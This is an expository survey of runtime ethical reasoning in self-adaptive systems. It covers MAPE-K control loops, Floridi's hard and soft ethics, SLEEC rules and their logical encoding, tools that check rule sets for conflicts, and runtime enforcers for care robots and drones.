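# Runtime ethical reasoning in self-adaptive systems: treating stakeholders' ethical preferences as requirements that change during operation

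## Self-adaptive systems and the ethical choices they make

A self-adaptive system is software that changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, in response to changes in itself, its surroundings or its goals. For example, a news site might add servers when a big story brings a rush of readers, or a health service might switch to a different provider when the usual one keeps failing. Research on such systems has mostly dealt with technical qualities like speed, cost and energy use.

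Runtime ethical reasoning is a newer and much smaller topic within the field. It deals with adaptations that affect people's privacy, dignity or fair treatment, or the natural environment, when the law allows several courses of action and people disagree about which to take. "Runtime" means during operation, as opposed to "design time", the period before deployment. The views that matter are those of the system's stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses or operates it, anyone it represents and anyone it affects.

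### The managed system and the managing system

Researchers do not agree on a single definition of self-adaptation. Weyns's textbook *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020) uses two principles. The external principle is that an observer sees the system handle change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The internal principle is that engineers build the system in two distinct parts. The managed system does the work that users want done. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system when necessary.

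Weyns's main example is a health assistance service. A device samples a patient's vital signs, and a medical service analyses them. Depending on the result, the software notifies a pharmacy to deliver new medication, changes the dose, or alerts medical staff. The patient can also press a panic button. The managed system handles all of these tasks. Several outside companies offer each of these services, at different prices and with failure rates that drift over time. The managing system tracks the prices and failures and chooses among the companies to keep the average failure rate below a threshold at the lowest cost.

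Research on self-adaptive systems grew out of a concern that computing systems were becoming too complex for skilled staff to install, configure and maintain, as IBM warned in a manifesto in October 2001. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, had chosen the word "autonomic" for a speech that March, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described systems that would manage themselves once administrators had given them high-level objectives. Relieving operators remained the main aim for some years. *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (2021), a survey of the research community, reports that the field recognized uncertainty as central to the subject around 2010. Engineers often cannot know before deployment what conditions their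 software will meet.

In Weyns's model, the managing system reads its goals in a machine-readable form, and people can change those goals during operation. Tightening the permitted failure rate only requires replacing one number. Adding a new kind of goal, such as a limit on response time, also requires changing the managing system and often the sensors. The same is true of ethical goals. If the system cannot detect birds, people cannot limit disturbance to them just by changing a setting.

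### Once round the MAPE-K loop

The managing system is usually a control loop called MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. Kephart and Chess described it in 2003, and *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a research roadmap, still uses it to sort the literature.

One of Weyns's exercises gives the health service two goals: across 100 calls to outside services, no more than 10% should fail, and the cost should be as low as possible. Let C be the set of possible configurations (choices of provider), f(c) the expected failure rate of a configuration c, and k(c) its cost. Among the configurations in C with f(c) ≤ 0.10, the loop has to find the one with the lowest k(c).

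Suppose that 14 of the last 100 calls failed. One turn of the loop goes like this:

- **Monitor.** Probes in the managed system report the failed calls, and the monitor updates the knowledge: the loop's models of the managed system, its environment and its goals.
- **Analyse.** The analyser compares 14% with the permitted 10% and concludes that the system has to change. It then examines the alternative configurations, which the literature calls adaptation options, as *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) explains, and estimates f and k for each.
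- **Plan.** The planner works out the steps that lead from the present configuration to the best option.
- **Execute.** The executor carries out the steps. It has to wait until the failing provider has no call in progress before removing it, or a patient's request could vanish halfway.

Then the loop repeats, and the monitor's new data show whether the failure rate fell. If no option meets the goals in the time available, the managing system can switch to a safe configuration or refer the decision to a person.

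Ethical considerations could enter this loop most directly where the analyser compares options, but so far they mostly have not. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, found that most methods choose by estimated benefit, usually to technical quality, and that some also count the cost of making the change. Very few estimate risk, meaning the likelihood and consequences of an uncertain effect. Mahdavi Hezavehi wants risk included partly because of users' privacy and safety, environmental impact, and ethical and legal concerns.

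### Requirements that the running system can inspect

In software engineering, a requirement states what a system must do or how well it must do it. "The alarm must reach medical staff" is a requirement, and so is the 10% limit on failed calls. *Requirements-Aware Systems*, by Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, describes the requirements model, which contains the system's goals, its requirements, and assumptions about the setting in which it will work. Analysts usually write this model before anyone builds the system, and it stays in the project's documents, so the finished program may satisfy every requirement without containing a record of any of them.

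That arrangement works when analysts understand the setting and it changes slowly. Sawyer and colleagues distinguish change from uncertainty. GridStix, a grid of sensors that monitors a river, can switch between three radio technologies according to battery health, water depth and the need for resilience. If designers know how the river changes, they can write the conditions for switching in advance. Otherwise, they have to make decisions with incomplete knowledge of the setting and of what the stakeholders want, and it would be useful to revise those decisions once the system is in use and better information comes in.

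Sawyer and colleagues aim their proposal at cases where designers can imagine some future scenarios but know that their list is incomplete. They think existing methods are enough when designers can list every scenario that might arise, and they expect no kind of self-adaptation to help when designers cannot even frame the possible scenarios.

For that middle ground, they want the requirements model kept in memory while the system runs. A runtime requirement is one that the running system represents explicitly, checks and can revise. Fickas and Feather had already published work on monitoring requirements in 1995, but monitoring only detects that behaviour has departed from a requirement and does not supply a remedy. A remedy such as replacing a slow web service with a faster one may break a different requirement, on cost or security, and a program can discover this in advance only if it has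 access to the whole model.

*Requirements reflection* (Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues, 2010) gave the idea its name. In programming, reflection means that a program holds a description of itself, and changing either one changes the other. If requirements worked this way, replacing a goal in the model would lead the system to replace the components that served the old goal. Maintenance staff could also query the running system to find out which assumptions lie behind a goal, and Sawyer and colleagues suspect that this may matter more than anything the software does with the model on its own.

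Requirements of this sort often have to be looser than traditional ones. Sawyer and colleagues had developed a language called RELAX to express such requirements. In their example, office devices must synchronise when their owner enters the room and every 30 minutes after that. Under the relaxed version, they must synchronise as early as possible after the owner enters and at intervals as close as possible to 30 minutes. The system may then lengthen the interval if a critical requirement needs the resources. RELAX was formally defined in fuzzy logic, which allows a condition to hold to a degree, but at that point no implementation monitored relaxed requirements in a running system.

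Another of their examples is much closer to ethics. A home energy system adjusts the heating room by room, and the household's comfort, the bill and the needs of individual members conflict. Engineers commonly give each objective a weight and add up the scores. Sawyer and colleagues object that the right weights are very hard to find and that a single total hides the conflict between objectives. They would rather involve users in the decision. They were not writing about ethics, but Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, include whether to turn down the thermostat to save energy among the everyday moral choices they expect software to make on people's behalf.

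### Hard and soft ethics

Many laws govern what a company may do with data from a bedroom sensor, but none sets the temperature of the bedroom. Engineers who write about ethical choices in software usually describe this difference with two terms from philosophy, whose meanings they have changed.

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) distinguished hard ethics from soft ethics by their relation to the law. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning people use to make, shape or change law. Floridi's examples are the dismantling of apartheid legislation in South Africa, Iceland's law requiring employers to prove that they pay women and men equally, and Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. Since hard ethics can oppose the law, a person may have a moral duty to do something illegal. Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after Parks's illegal refusal to give up her bus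 seat to a white passenger.

Soft ethics covers the same moral questions as hard ethics but asks what one ought to do beyond what existing law requires, without opposing or circumventing the law. Floridi calls it "post-compliance ethics". The case for it is that the law distinguishes legal actions from illegal ones but doesn't identify which legal actions are good.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, illustrates both hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics informed the negotiations that produced it. Its 99 articles leave grey areas, which 173 non-binding explanatory recitals help to interpret, and soft ethics helps to interpret the recitals. In a shorter restatement of the argument, Floridi writes that ethics comes both before and after the law.

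Engineers have turned hard ethics into rules that a machine can follow. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) define hard ethics as the non-negotiable constraints imposed by law, regulation and safety. These constraints form an "envelope", and soft ethics is the range of defensible choices inside it. Donati and colleagues quote Floridi's definition and then treat hard ethics in a similar way. In their examples, a website that sells train tickets satisfies hard ethics by complying with the GDPR, and a care robot does so by keeping its patients safe. Soft ethics varies from person to person. For example, one traveller's digital assistant automatically selects a contribution to decarbonisation, and the robot refrains from forcing a patient to take a pill when doing so would injure the patient's dignity.

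The fixed legal limit is a sensible engineering convention, since few people would want a care robot that breaks the law on principle. But it leaves the vocabulary without a word for moral criticism of the law itself, and it makes everything within the limit depend on how good the law is. Floridi thinks relying on soft ethics is a mistake where governments disregard human rights. Donati and colleagues accept a version of this point, acknowledging that the room their approach gives individuals depends on the quality of the surrounding laws.

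The meaning of soft ethics has also changed. Floridi's soft ethics is about what people and organisations ought to do. Donati and colleagues add the freedom to choose according to one's own priorities within the law, and they aim to describe people's moral choices without judging them. A selfish or unkind preference can therefore belong to soft ethics in their sense. The literature on self-adaptive systems mostly follows the engineers' usage, in which hard ethics means the limits that the system may not cross, soft ethics means the choices left open within those limits, and an ethical preference is a stakeholder's view of how the system should make those choices.

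### The environmental monitoring drone

Autili and colleagues illustrate their argument with an autonomous drone that monitors the environment, though they report no working version of it. In flight, the drone adjusts its route, the sensors it uses and how it collects data. It has to balance monitoring accuracy against battery consumption, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of nearby communities, while obeying regulations. Aviation safety rules and airspace restrictions belong to hard ethics, while the trade-off between data quality, privacy and ecological impact belongs to soft ethics.

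The software that flies the drone and records the data is the managed system, and the loop that alters routes and sensor settings is the managing system. Suppose the managing system's analysis produces two options, both lawful and within the battery's range. In the first, the drone flies low and often, which yields better data but takes a camera past people's gardens and disturbs nesting birds. In the second, it flies higher and less often, and the data are poorer. The health service could choose by calculation because somebody had already decided that the best configuration was the cheapest one with at most 10% failures. Nobody has made an equivalent decision for the drone, and its stakeholders would disagree about it.

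Those stakeholders include conservation agencies, the drone's operators, regulators and local residents. They may disagree with one another, and a single stakeholder may have conflicting preferences. An agency, for example, can want more flights to collect data and fewer for the birds' sake. Many residents will never operate the drone, see its data or deal with its operators, but it still affects them when it flies overhead, as it does passing walkers. Autili and colleagues count such people among those whose preferences matter, and acknowledge that it is difficult to account for people who cannot or do not take part. The animals are not stakeholders in the usual sense, but their interests are included through the people who speak for them and through what Autili and colleagues call environmental "drivers", which they list alongside human and societal ones.

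What people find acceptable also varies with place and time. Residents may expect more privacy near their homes than in a protected reserve. How much disturbance to wildlife is acceptable may depend on the season or current conservation priorities. A community event can create a conflict over a field where there was none the day before.

### Where the disagreement lies

Weyns's textbook lists ethics among the field's open challenges. Proposals for addressing it differ over who should make a choice like the drone's, and when. In one approach, designers and the people they consult decide before deployment how the drone should behave and write the decision down, for instance as SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rules, each with a default obligation and ordered exceptions). In another, a component intervenes when the running system breaks explicit rules, which people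 can replace during operation. Autili and colleagues go further and propose treating individuals' ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system elicits, represents and revises as it works.

These positions differ on whether anyone can reliably capture stakeholders' ethical preferences, when a system should revise them, how it should settle conflicts between stakeholders, and whether anyone can give assurance about a system whose ethical requirements keep changing.

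## The case for settling the ethics before deployment

Before the drone takes off, conservation agencies, regulators and residents could debate how low it should fly and agree on how close it may come to houses and nests. Engineers would write the agreement down as rules, and the software would follow them.

One reason to settle the ethics before deployment concerns who has the authority to decide moral questions. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) find it implausible that handing a hard moral question to a machine would resolve it. People who disagreed about the question would then disagree about whether the machine's answer was legitimate. They think legitimacy comes from a procedure in which users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public help write the rules. They don't promise that this will produce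 agreement, since discussion may uncover deeper disagreement than anyone expected, and people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

Written rules also have practical advantages. A patient's daughter can read a rule and object to it, and engineers can search a finite list of rules for contradictions. If a system follows mathematically specified rules, engineers can potentially prove properties of its high-level behaviour, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out, but a system that learns new ethical principles and preferences is likely to be hard to verify. If the system harms someone, an investigator can trace the action to a rule and the rule to the people who approved it, which is much harder when the software inferred the preference from someone's recent behaviour.

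Settling the ethics first also leaves open the option of not building the system. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a five-stage process for the SLEEC rules introduced above. If any stage fails permanently, for instance because stakeholders can't agree on the requirements, the project stops, which they count as a good outcome. The drone might well not meet this demanding standard.

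### From principles to rules

Townsend and colleagues developed the method for writing SLEEC rules, using the example of a robot that helps a person dress at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen and a connection to the home's lights and curtains. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

In the first of the method's five stages, stakeholders list the principles that matter in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, avoiding harm, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add others from laws, professional codes and cultural sources. They leave the list unranked because they think the importance of a principle depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, the main principles are benefiting the user, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.

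These are too abstract for a robot to follow, so in the second stage stakeholders choose a concrete stand-in, or proxy, for each one, such as consent for autonomy. They then match the proxies to the robot's capabilities. A robot can't follow a rule about distress unless it can detect distress, and a motion sensor with a camera raises privacy worries that an infrared sensor mostly avoids. This produces simple preliminary rules, such as one requiring the robot to open the curtains when the user tells it to.

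The third stage is to look for ways a preliminary rule could do harm. Here, the user might be undressed. The fourth is to resolve the resulting conflict between autonomy and privacy. Stakeholders judge which principle matters more in this situation, and if they choose privacy, they add a hedge clause: unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

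In the fifth stage, they record the clause's effects and look for new problems. This clause is good for privacy and for explaining the robot's behaviour, but bad for autonomy and possibly for the user's psychological health, since a person whose robot refuses an instruction may become very upset. So they add another exception, and the rule becomes:

When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless the user is undressed. In that case, it keeps them closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

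The process repeats from the third stage until further refinement no longer adds confidence. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can list every exception, and they present the method as a proof of concept that sets aside many feasibility questions.

The record of effects is valuable because anyone can look up where privacy was overridden and by what. But the curtain rule also protects the user's privacy against the user's own instruction. The robot refuses a user who calmly explains that they don't mind being seen, but obeys one who becomes distressed. Stakeholders could add an exception for people who don't mind, but the robot would then need to know who those people are.

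### What "unless" means

A computer needs a more exact version of the rule. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translate SLEEC rules into classical logic. Most of the difficulty is in translating the word "unless".

"Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that if Ana is not in Rome, she attends. Many listeners would also infer that if she is in Rome, she stays away. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that Ana may join remotely from Rome. Troquard and colleagues therefore treat what listeners infer here as a suggestion, not as part of the sentence's meaning. Following the logician W. V. O. Quine, they define "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, or "if not ψ, then φ".

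SLEEC rules usually add "in which case", which fills in what happens when the exception holds. "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" becomes:

(¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

For a rule with several exceptions, Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it. Let C₀ be the condition that triggers the rule and O₀ the default obligation, and let C₁ and C₂ be exceptions with obligations O₁ and O₂. The rule then breaks down into three statements:

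- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

For the curtains, let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be an obligation to open the curtains, *n* an obligation not to open them and *s* an obligation to explain. The whole rule is:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The robot's sensors supply the values of *a*, *d* and *h*, and standard logic software works out the obligation. Troquard and colleagues ran the example in two logic programming systems and got the expected answers. They also proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set. This matters less in practice because the sets written so far are small.

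*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) raises the objection that Quine's reading makes "unless" equivalent to "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. Troquard and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but argue that it does no harm, because "in which case" ties each obligation to its own condition, so the order of the exceptions matters again.

### The care robot's training rule

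The order of the exceptions can matter a great deal to a patient. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, and built software that enforces them while the robot runs. One of the rules covers training sessions. When the patient is not exercising, the robot waits for a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

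1. unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages the patient;
2. unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case it asks on its screen how the patient wants to go on;
3. unless the exercises have given the patient physical problems, in which case it tells the patient that it is suspending the session, and alerts the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard and colleagues' nested translation. The table below applies it to every combination of the three exceptions, assuming that the patient is not exercising. The last column gives the result under a different reading, where the last exception that holds always wins.

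| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | Nested reading | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Show next exercise | Show next exercise |
| No | No | Yes | **Show next exercise** | Alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Show next exercise | Ask the patient |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Show next exercise** | Alert nurse |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
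| Yes | No | Yes | **Encourage** | Alert nurse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

Under the nested reading, the patient has physical problems in four rows, but the robot alerts the nurse in only one of them. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts a shoulder, the first exception is false, so the software never reaches the third and the patient gets the next exercise a minute later. A patient who stops early because of pain gets encouragement first.

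De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately have the robot encourage the patient first. They want its response to be proportionate, and starting with encouragement helps it tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem without interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They also say that the robot's main mission logic, rather than the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems.

That answer is sensible for severe problems, because the response to a collapse shouldn't depend on how many squats the patient has done. But it moves the most important decision in the session out of the rules that stakeholders read and into software that the SLEEC process doesn't cover. It may also miss the patient with the sore shoulder, whose problem could be too mild to trigger the emergency logic but is still a reason not to start the next exercise.

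The other reading would close this gap. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could bracket the exceptions differently, and Calinescu and colleagues' definition of SLEEC rules seems to require it. Under that definition, if any exception holds, the response attached to the outermost one replaces the default. The nurse would then hear about every physical problem. But a patient who needed encouragement earlier and then finished all the repetitions would get a question on the screen instead of the next exercise. The two readings give different results in half of the table's rows, although the English wording of the rule is the same for both. Public debate about a rule is less useful if the participants read it differently, so they should probably debate the table as well.

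Expert review may not catch this sort of problem. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC rules, and they generally rated the nine rules as correct and effective. The interviews led to a new rule and several revisions. They also exposed a disagreement over the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent, which two experts thought protected autonomy and one thought merely reflected a legal requirement. But all four worked in computing-related fields, and a nurse might have asked sooner about the patient who finishes the set in pain.

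### Finding contradictions

The obvious fix is to add a separate rule that suspends the session for any physical problem, but the two rules would sometimes conflict. For example, one could require the system to show the next exercise while the other required it to suspend the session. A careful reader might notice this conflict in a set of nine rules, but finding conflicts in larger sets requires software.

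Two tools do most of this rule checking. SLEEC-TK translates each rule into a process that describes which events may happen and when. A model checker (a program that explores all possible behaviours of a model) then compares the rules in pairs for conflicts, where no system could always obey both rules, and for redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events satisfies them all.

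Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate both tools on a home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not assent, the robot must not call for four minutes. SLEEC-TK reports that these rules conflict. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the first rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but the second forbids any call until the fourth.

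LEGOS-SLEEC finds a worse problem with the second rule, which forbids the robot to call for help for someone lying unconscious on the floor because an unconscious person can't assent. The rule was meant to protect autonomy, but following it could kill someone. The tool classes the rule set as over-restrictive because the rules block something the robot is there to do.

Calinescu and colleagues fix both faults by changing the second rule. The ban on calling now applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent, and it lasts for one minute. The robot must therefore now be able to check whether the person is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a response.

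The software can prove that the revised rules no longer conflict, but not that this was the right repair. Shortening the ban means that a conscious person's refusal binds the robot for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. Stakeholders could instead have kept the longer ban and made an exception for smoke alarms. Choosing between these repairs is an ethical decision that is easy to mistake for debugging.

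Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, list five checks that their tool performs:

- **Vacuous conflict:** triggering the rule always leads to a violation of some rule.
- **Situational conflict:** triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations, as with the fall and the smoke alarm.
- **Redundancy:** removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules make some desirable behaviour impossible.
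- **Insufficiency:** a system could obey every rule and still do something undesirable.

The last two checks depend on people telling the tool which behaviours are desirable and undesirable. If nobody thinks of the unconscious patient, the tool won't test that case.

In a preliminary study, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, a philosopher and two engineers, wrote 233 rules for several systems, and LEGOS-SLEEC found 40 problems in the rules. This is good evidence that experts from different fields write rules that clash, and that software can catch many of the clashes before they cause harm. The participants complained that the tool's reports contained too much irrelevant information. Four people all resolved problems faster with an improved version, although autocomplete accounted for some of the gain. The tool's advice was less useful when it listed more than about four rules that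 might need changing.

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a design against them. In another of Calinescu and colleagues' examples, the designers make the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification software produces a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot calls for help after five minutes instead of four. The engineers can then correct the design before building the robot, and existing tools can generate code from the corrected model. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) teaches the whole process, from writing rules to verifying a design, with the dressing robot as its example.

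A proof of this kind covers only the model. If the robot mishears "no" as "yes", it will violate the intent of a rule while formally obeying it. Calinescu and colleagues list the link between concepts like consent and what the robot actually senses and does as an open problem.

### Fixed rules for a system that adapts

These examples are mostly about robots in general. A self-adaptive system adds a difficulty because its managing system keeps changing the configuration, and an adaptation that makes technical sense may break an ethical rule. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) try to deal with this by putting human values into the same model as the requirements that drive adaptation.

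The example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The model has three kinds of goals. Functional goals cover ordinary work, such as collecting vital signs. Adaptation goals specify how the system should change when circumstances change. Normative goals express values, and each one has a recorded source, principle and proxy. For instance, the goal of obtaining consent for monitoring comes from medical ethics and data protection law and serves the principle of autonomy. Analysts break the goals down into tasks, and software translates the tasks into SLEEC rules that LEGOS-SLEEC can check.

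The check found a conflict that would have been easy to miss. It arises when a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the sensors are tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent profile forbids outdoor tracking, but another rule requires the system to continue any tracking it has started. The controller can't satisfy both rules, so it gets stuck. Because the model links each rule to a goal, the analysts could see that adjusting to the patient's consent clashed with monitoring the patient's health. Silva Junior and colleagues show that the approach is feasible in one case study. They want people to settle such conflicts at design time where possible and during operation where necessary.

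The example also answers the common complaint that fixed rules treat everyone alike, because the system responds to changes in the patient's consent while the rules stay the same. Troquard and colleagues go further with a post office machine that normally calls customers in order but can let a customer with a disability go first if an earlier customer has agreed in advance to give way. Ana holds number 3 and is happy to give way to blind people, and Luc, who is blind and wants priority, holds number 5. The machine calls Luc and thanks Ana. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule language that similarly allows for constants whose values people set at deployment, including to reflect a user's preferences.

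So designers can settle the ethics in advance without ignoring individuals, but they have to anticipate which preferences will matter and include each one in a rule. Calinescu and colleagues concede that an individual's social or cultural preferences may be unknown until deployment, and they think that agents in open, human settings will have to adapt to norms that nobody specified beforehand. They see no settled way yet to do this while keeping the formal guarantees, and regard it as an open problem.

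### Building in a theory or a ranking

In an older version of this position, designers give the machine a general ethical principle, or a ranking of principles, and the machine uses it to decide what to do in each case. The designers still settle the ethics in advance, but they don't have to foresee every situation.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks forbidden ones. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, later built a related component called a consequence engine. Before acting, the robot uses an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings to estimate how much each possible next action would harm itself and others. It then chooses an action based on these estimates, putting human safety ahead of its own. This is a simple form of consequentialism, the view that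 whether an action is right depends on its results.

They tested it with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans, in an arena with an area that represented a hole. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot left its own route to intercept it. When two did so at once, the robot often dithered, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. Its principle was clear but included no reason to stick with one rescue once it had started.

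Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, used a ranking instead. Designers list ethical principles in order of importance, and the software labels each plan with the principles it would violate. The system prefers a plan that violates none. If every plan violates something, as may happen when an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing, it picks the least bad plan according to the ranking. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their program always chose this way. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined the two approaches. Their robot simulated the outcomes of its plans and chose among them using explicit rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and they could verify the part that made the choice.

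This work showed that engineers can verify an ethical decision procedure. SLEEC researchers took up the idea, and Getir Yaman and colleagues name the 2016 and 2019 papers among the early research they build on. However, SLEEC rules replace the single principle and the fixed ranking with trade-offs that stakeholders make one situation at a time. Others have continued with general principles, including Woodgate (2025), who in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* implements principles from moral philosophy in agents that must consider several stakeholders' needs.

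The usual objection to building in one ethical theory is that people disagree about which is right. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of respondents supported each of consequentialism, deontology (which judges actions by duties and rights) and virtue ethics. Proving that a machine follows its ranking won't persuade someone who rejects that ranking.

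Townsend and colleagues avoid the dispute by working with mid-level principles. A utilitarian can accept that fidelity and justice matter, even if only because they promote well-being. This works well until two principles conflict, when the utilitarian and the deontologist may well want different exceptions.

### Weighing several theories

Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, argues instead that if people can't agree on a moral theory, designers should make the machine uncertain about which theory is right. They give each theory a probability, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected moral value across all of them. It doesn't need to consult anyone's preferences at runtime to decide between the theories.

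In its simplest form, if pᵢ is the probability of theory i and vᵢ(a) is the value of action a according to that theory, the machine picks the action with the highest total:

V(a) = p₁v₁(a) + p₂v₂(a) + …

Suppose the drone's designers give a consequentialist theory a probability of 0.6 and a rights-based theory 0.4. Flying high scores 0 on both. Flying low scores +4 on the first theory, because the data are better, and −10 on the second, because it violates the residents' privacy. The expected score for flying low is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so the drone flies high, even though its designers think the theory that supports flying low is more likely. It seems reasonable to treat moral doubt this way, so that a serious wrong on a less likely theory can outweigh a modest gain on a more likely one.

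A point on one theory's scale may not be worth the same as a point on the other's. One proposed solution is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. If the designers do this over just these two options, flying low scores +1 on the first theory and −1 on the second, and flying high scores the reverse. The total for flying low is now 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, against −0.2 for flying high, so the drone flies low over the gardens. Rescaling has changed the answer, but few residents would recognise this technical decision as an ethical one.

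Somebody also has to choose the probabilities. Designers could do this openly and in advance, so Bogosian's proposal keeps much of the appeal of settling the ethics before deployment. But it doesn't remove the need to know what people want, because most plausible moral theories make the right action depend partly on that. Under a theory that values autonomy, it matters whether the residents consent, and many forms of consequentialism count how much the noise and the camera bother them. The "ethical uncertainty" that concerns Autili and colleagues is about what the people affected expect, so a machine could have it even if it were certain of its moral theory.

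## The case for explicit rules that can be replaced during operation

Rules that seem right during design can turn out to be wrong in use. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firefighting drone that films a building that may be on fire. When an operator starts the camera, the drone sounds an alarm. If someone is nearby, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm next to a person is antisocial. But if someone is nearby and the temperature is above 35°C, the rule requires neither action, since the heat suggests a fire. In a 36°C heatwave, the drone would therefore not have to fly home when it meets a bystander, even if nothing is burning.

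Raising one number would fix this, and that shouldn't require rebuilding the drone's software. People can take a middle position between fixed ethics and fully revisable preferences by writing the ethics as explicit rules and checking them before use. Engineers keep these rules in a separate component, which can load a new set while the rest of the system runs. A patient's daughter can still read the rules, and if she finds a mistake, someone can correct it without changing the rest of the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues tried their version, SLEEC@run.time, on the rehabilitation robot for people with diabetes, using the nine rules described earlier.

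### An enforcer around the machine

Putting ethics in a separate module is an old idea. Arkin's ethical governor for military robots was such a module, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how Shim and Arkin later adapted it to healthcare. Their governor monitors interactions between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and intervenes with words or gestures when its rules call for it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a "normative supervisor" for software that learns by trial and error. A theorem prover determines which actions comply with the norms in the current situation, and the supervisor removes the others before the software chooses.

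Runtime enforcement means watching a running system and intervening when its behaviour departs from a specification. Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2023), in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties*, built enforcers for a smart pillbox and for a ventilator developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of their enforcement blocks behaviour, such as by locking the pillbox if it contains the wrong number of pills. The rest repairs behaviour. For example, if a patient takes a pill late, the enforcer checks whether the next medicine would follow too soon, and skips it if so. SLEEC@run.time applies this repairing kind of enforcement to ethics.

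### The ethics state space

To say what the enforcer should achieve, De Sanctis and colleagues define an ethics state space, Σ. It describes the robot and its surroundings, but only in the respects that matter for the ethical principles of the people involved. They divide it into three regions:

- **Ethics-respectful:** no rule is triggered. This definition assumes that the rule set is complete, so that it covers all the relevant principles in that setting.
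- **Ethics-critical:** the conditions of at least one rule hold. The robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but some sequence of corrective actions would put it right.
- **Ethics-disregarding:** the behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. This can happen because the robot has no rules, because the rules have a gap, or because the robot fails to do what they require.

A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, fulfilling some set of obligations returns it to the respectful region.

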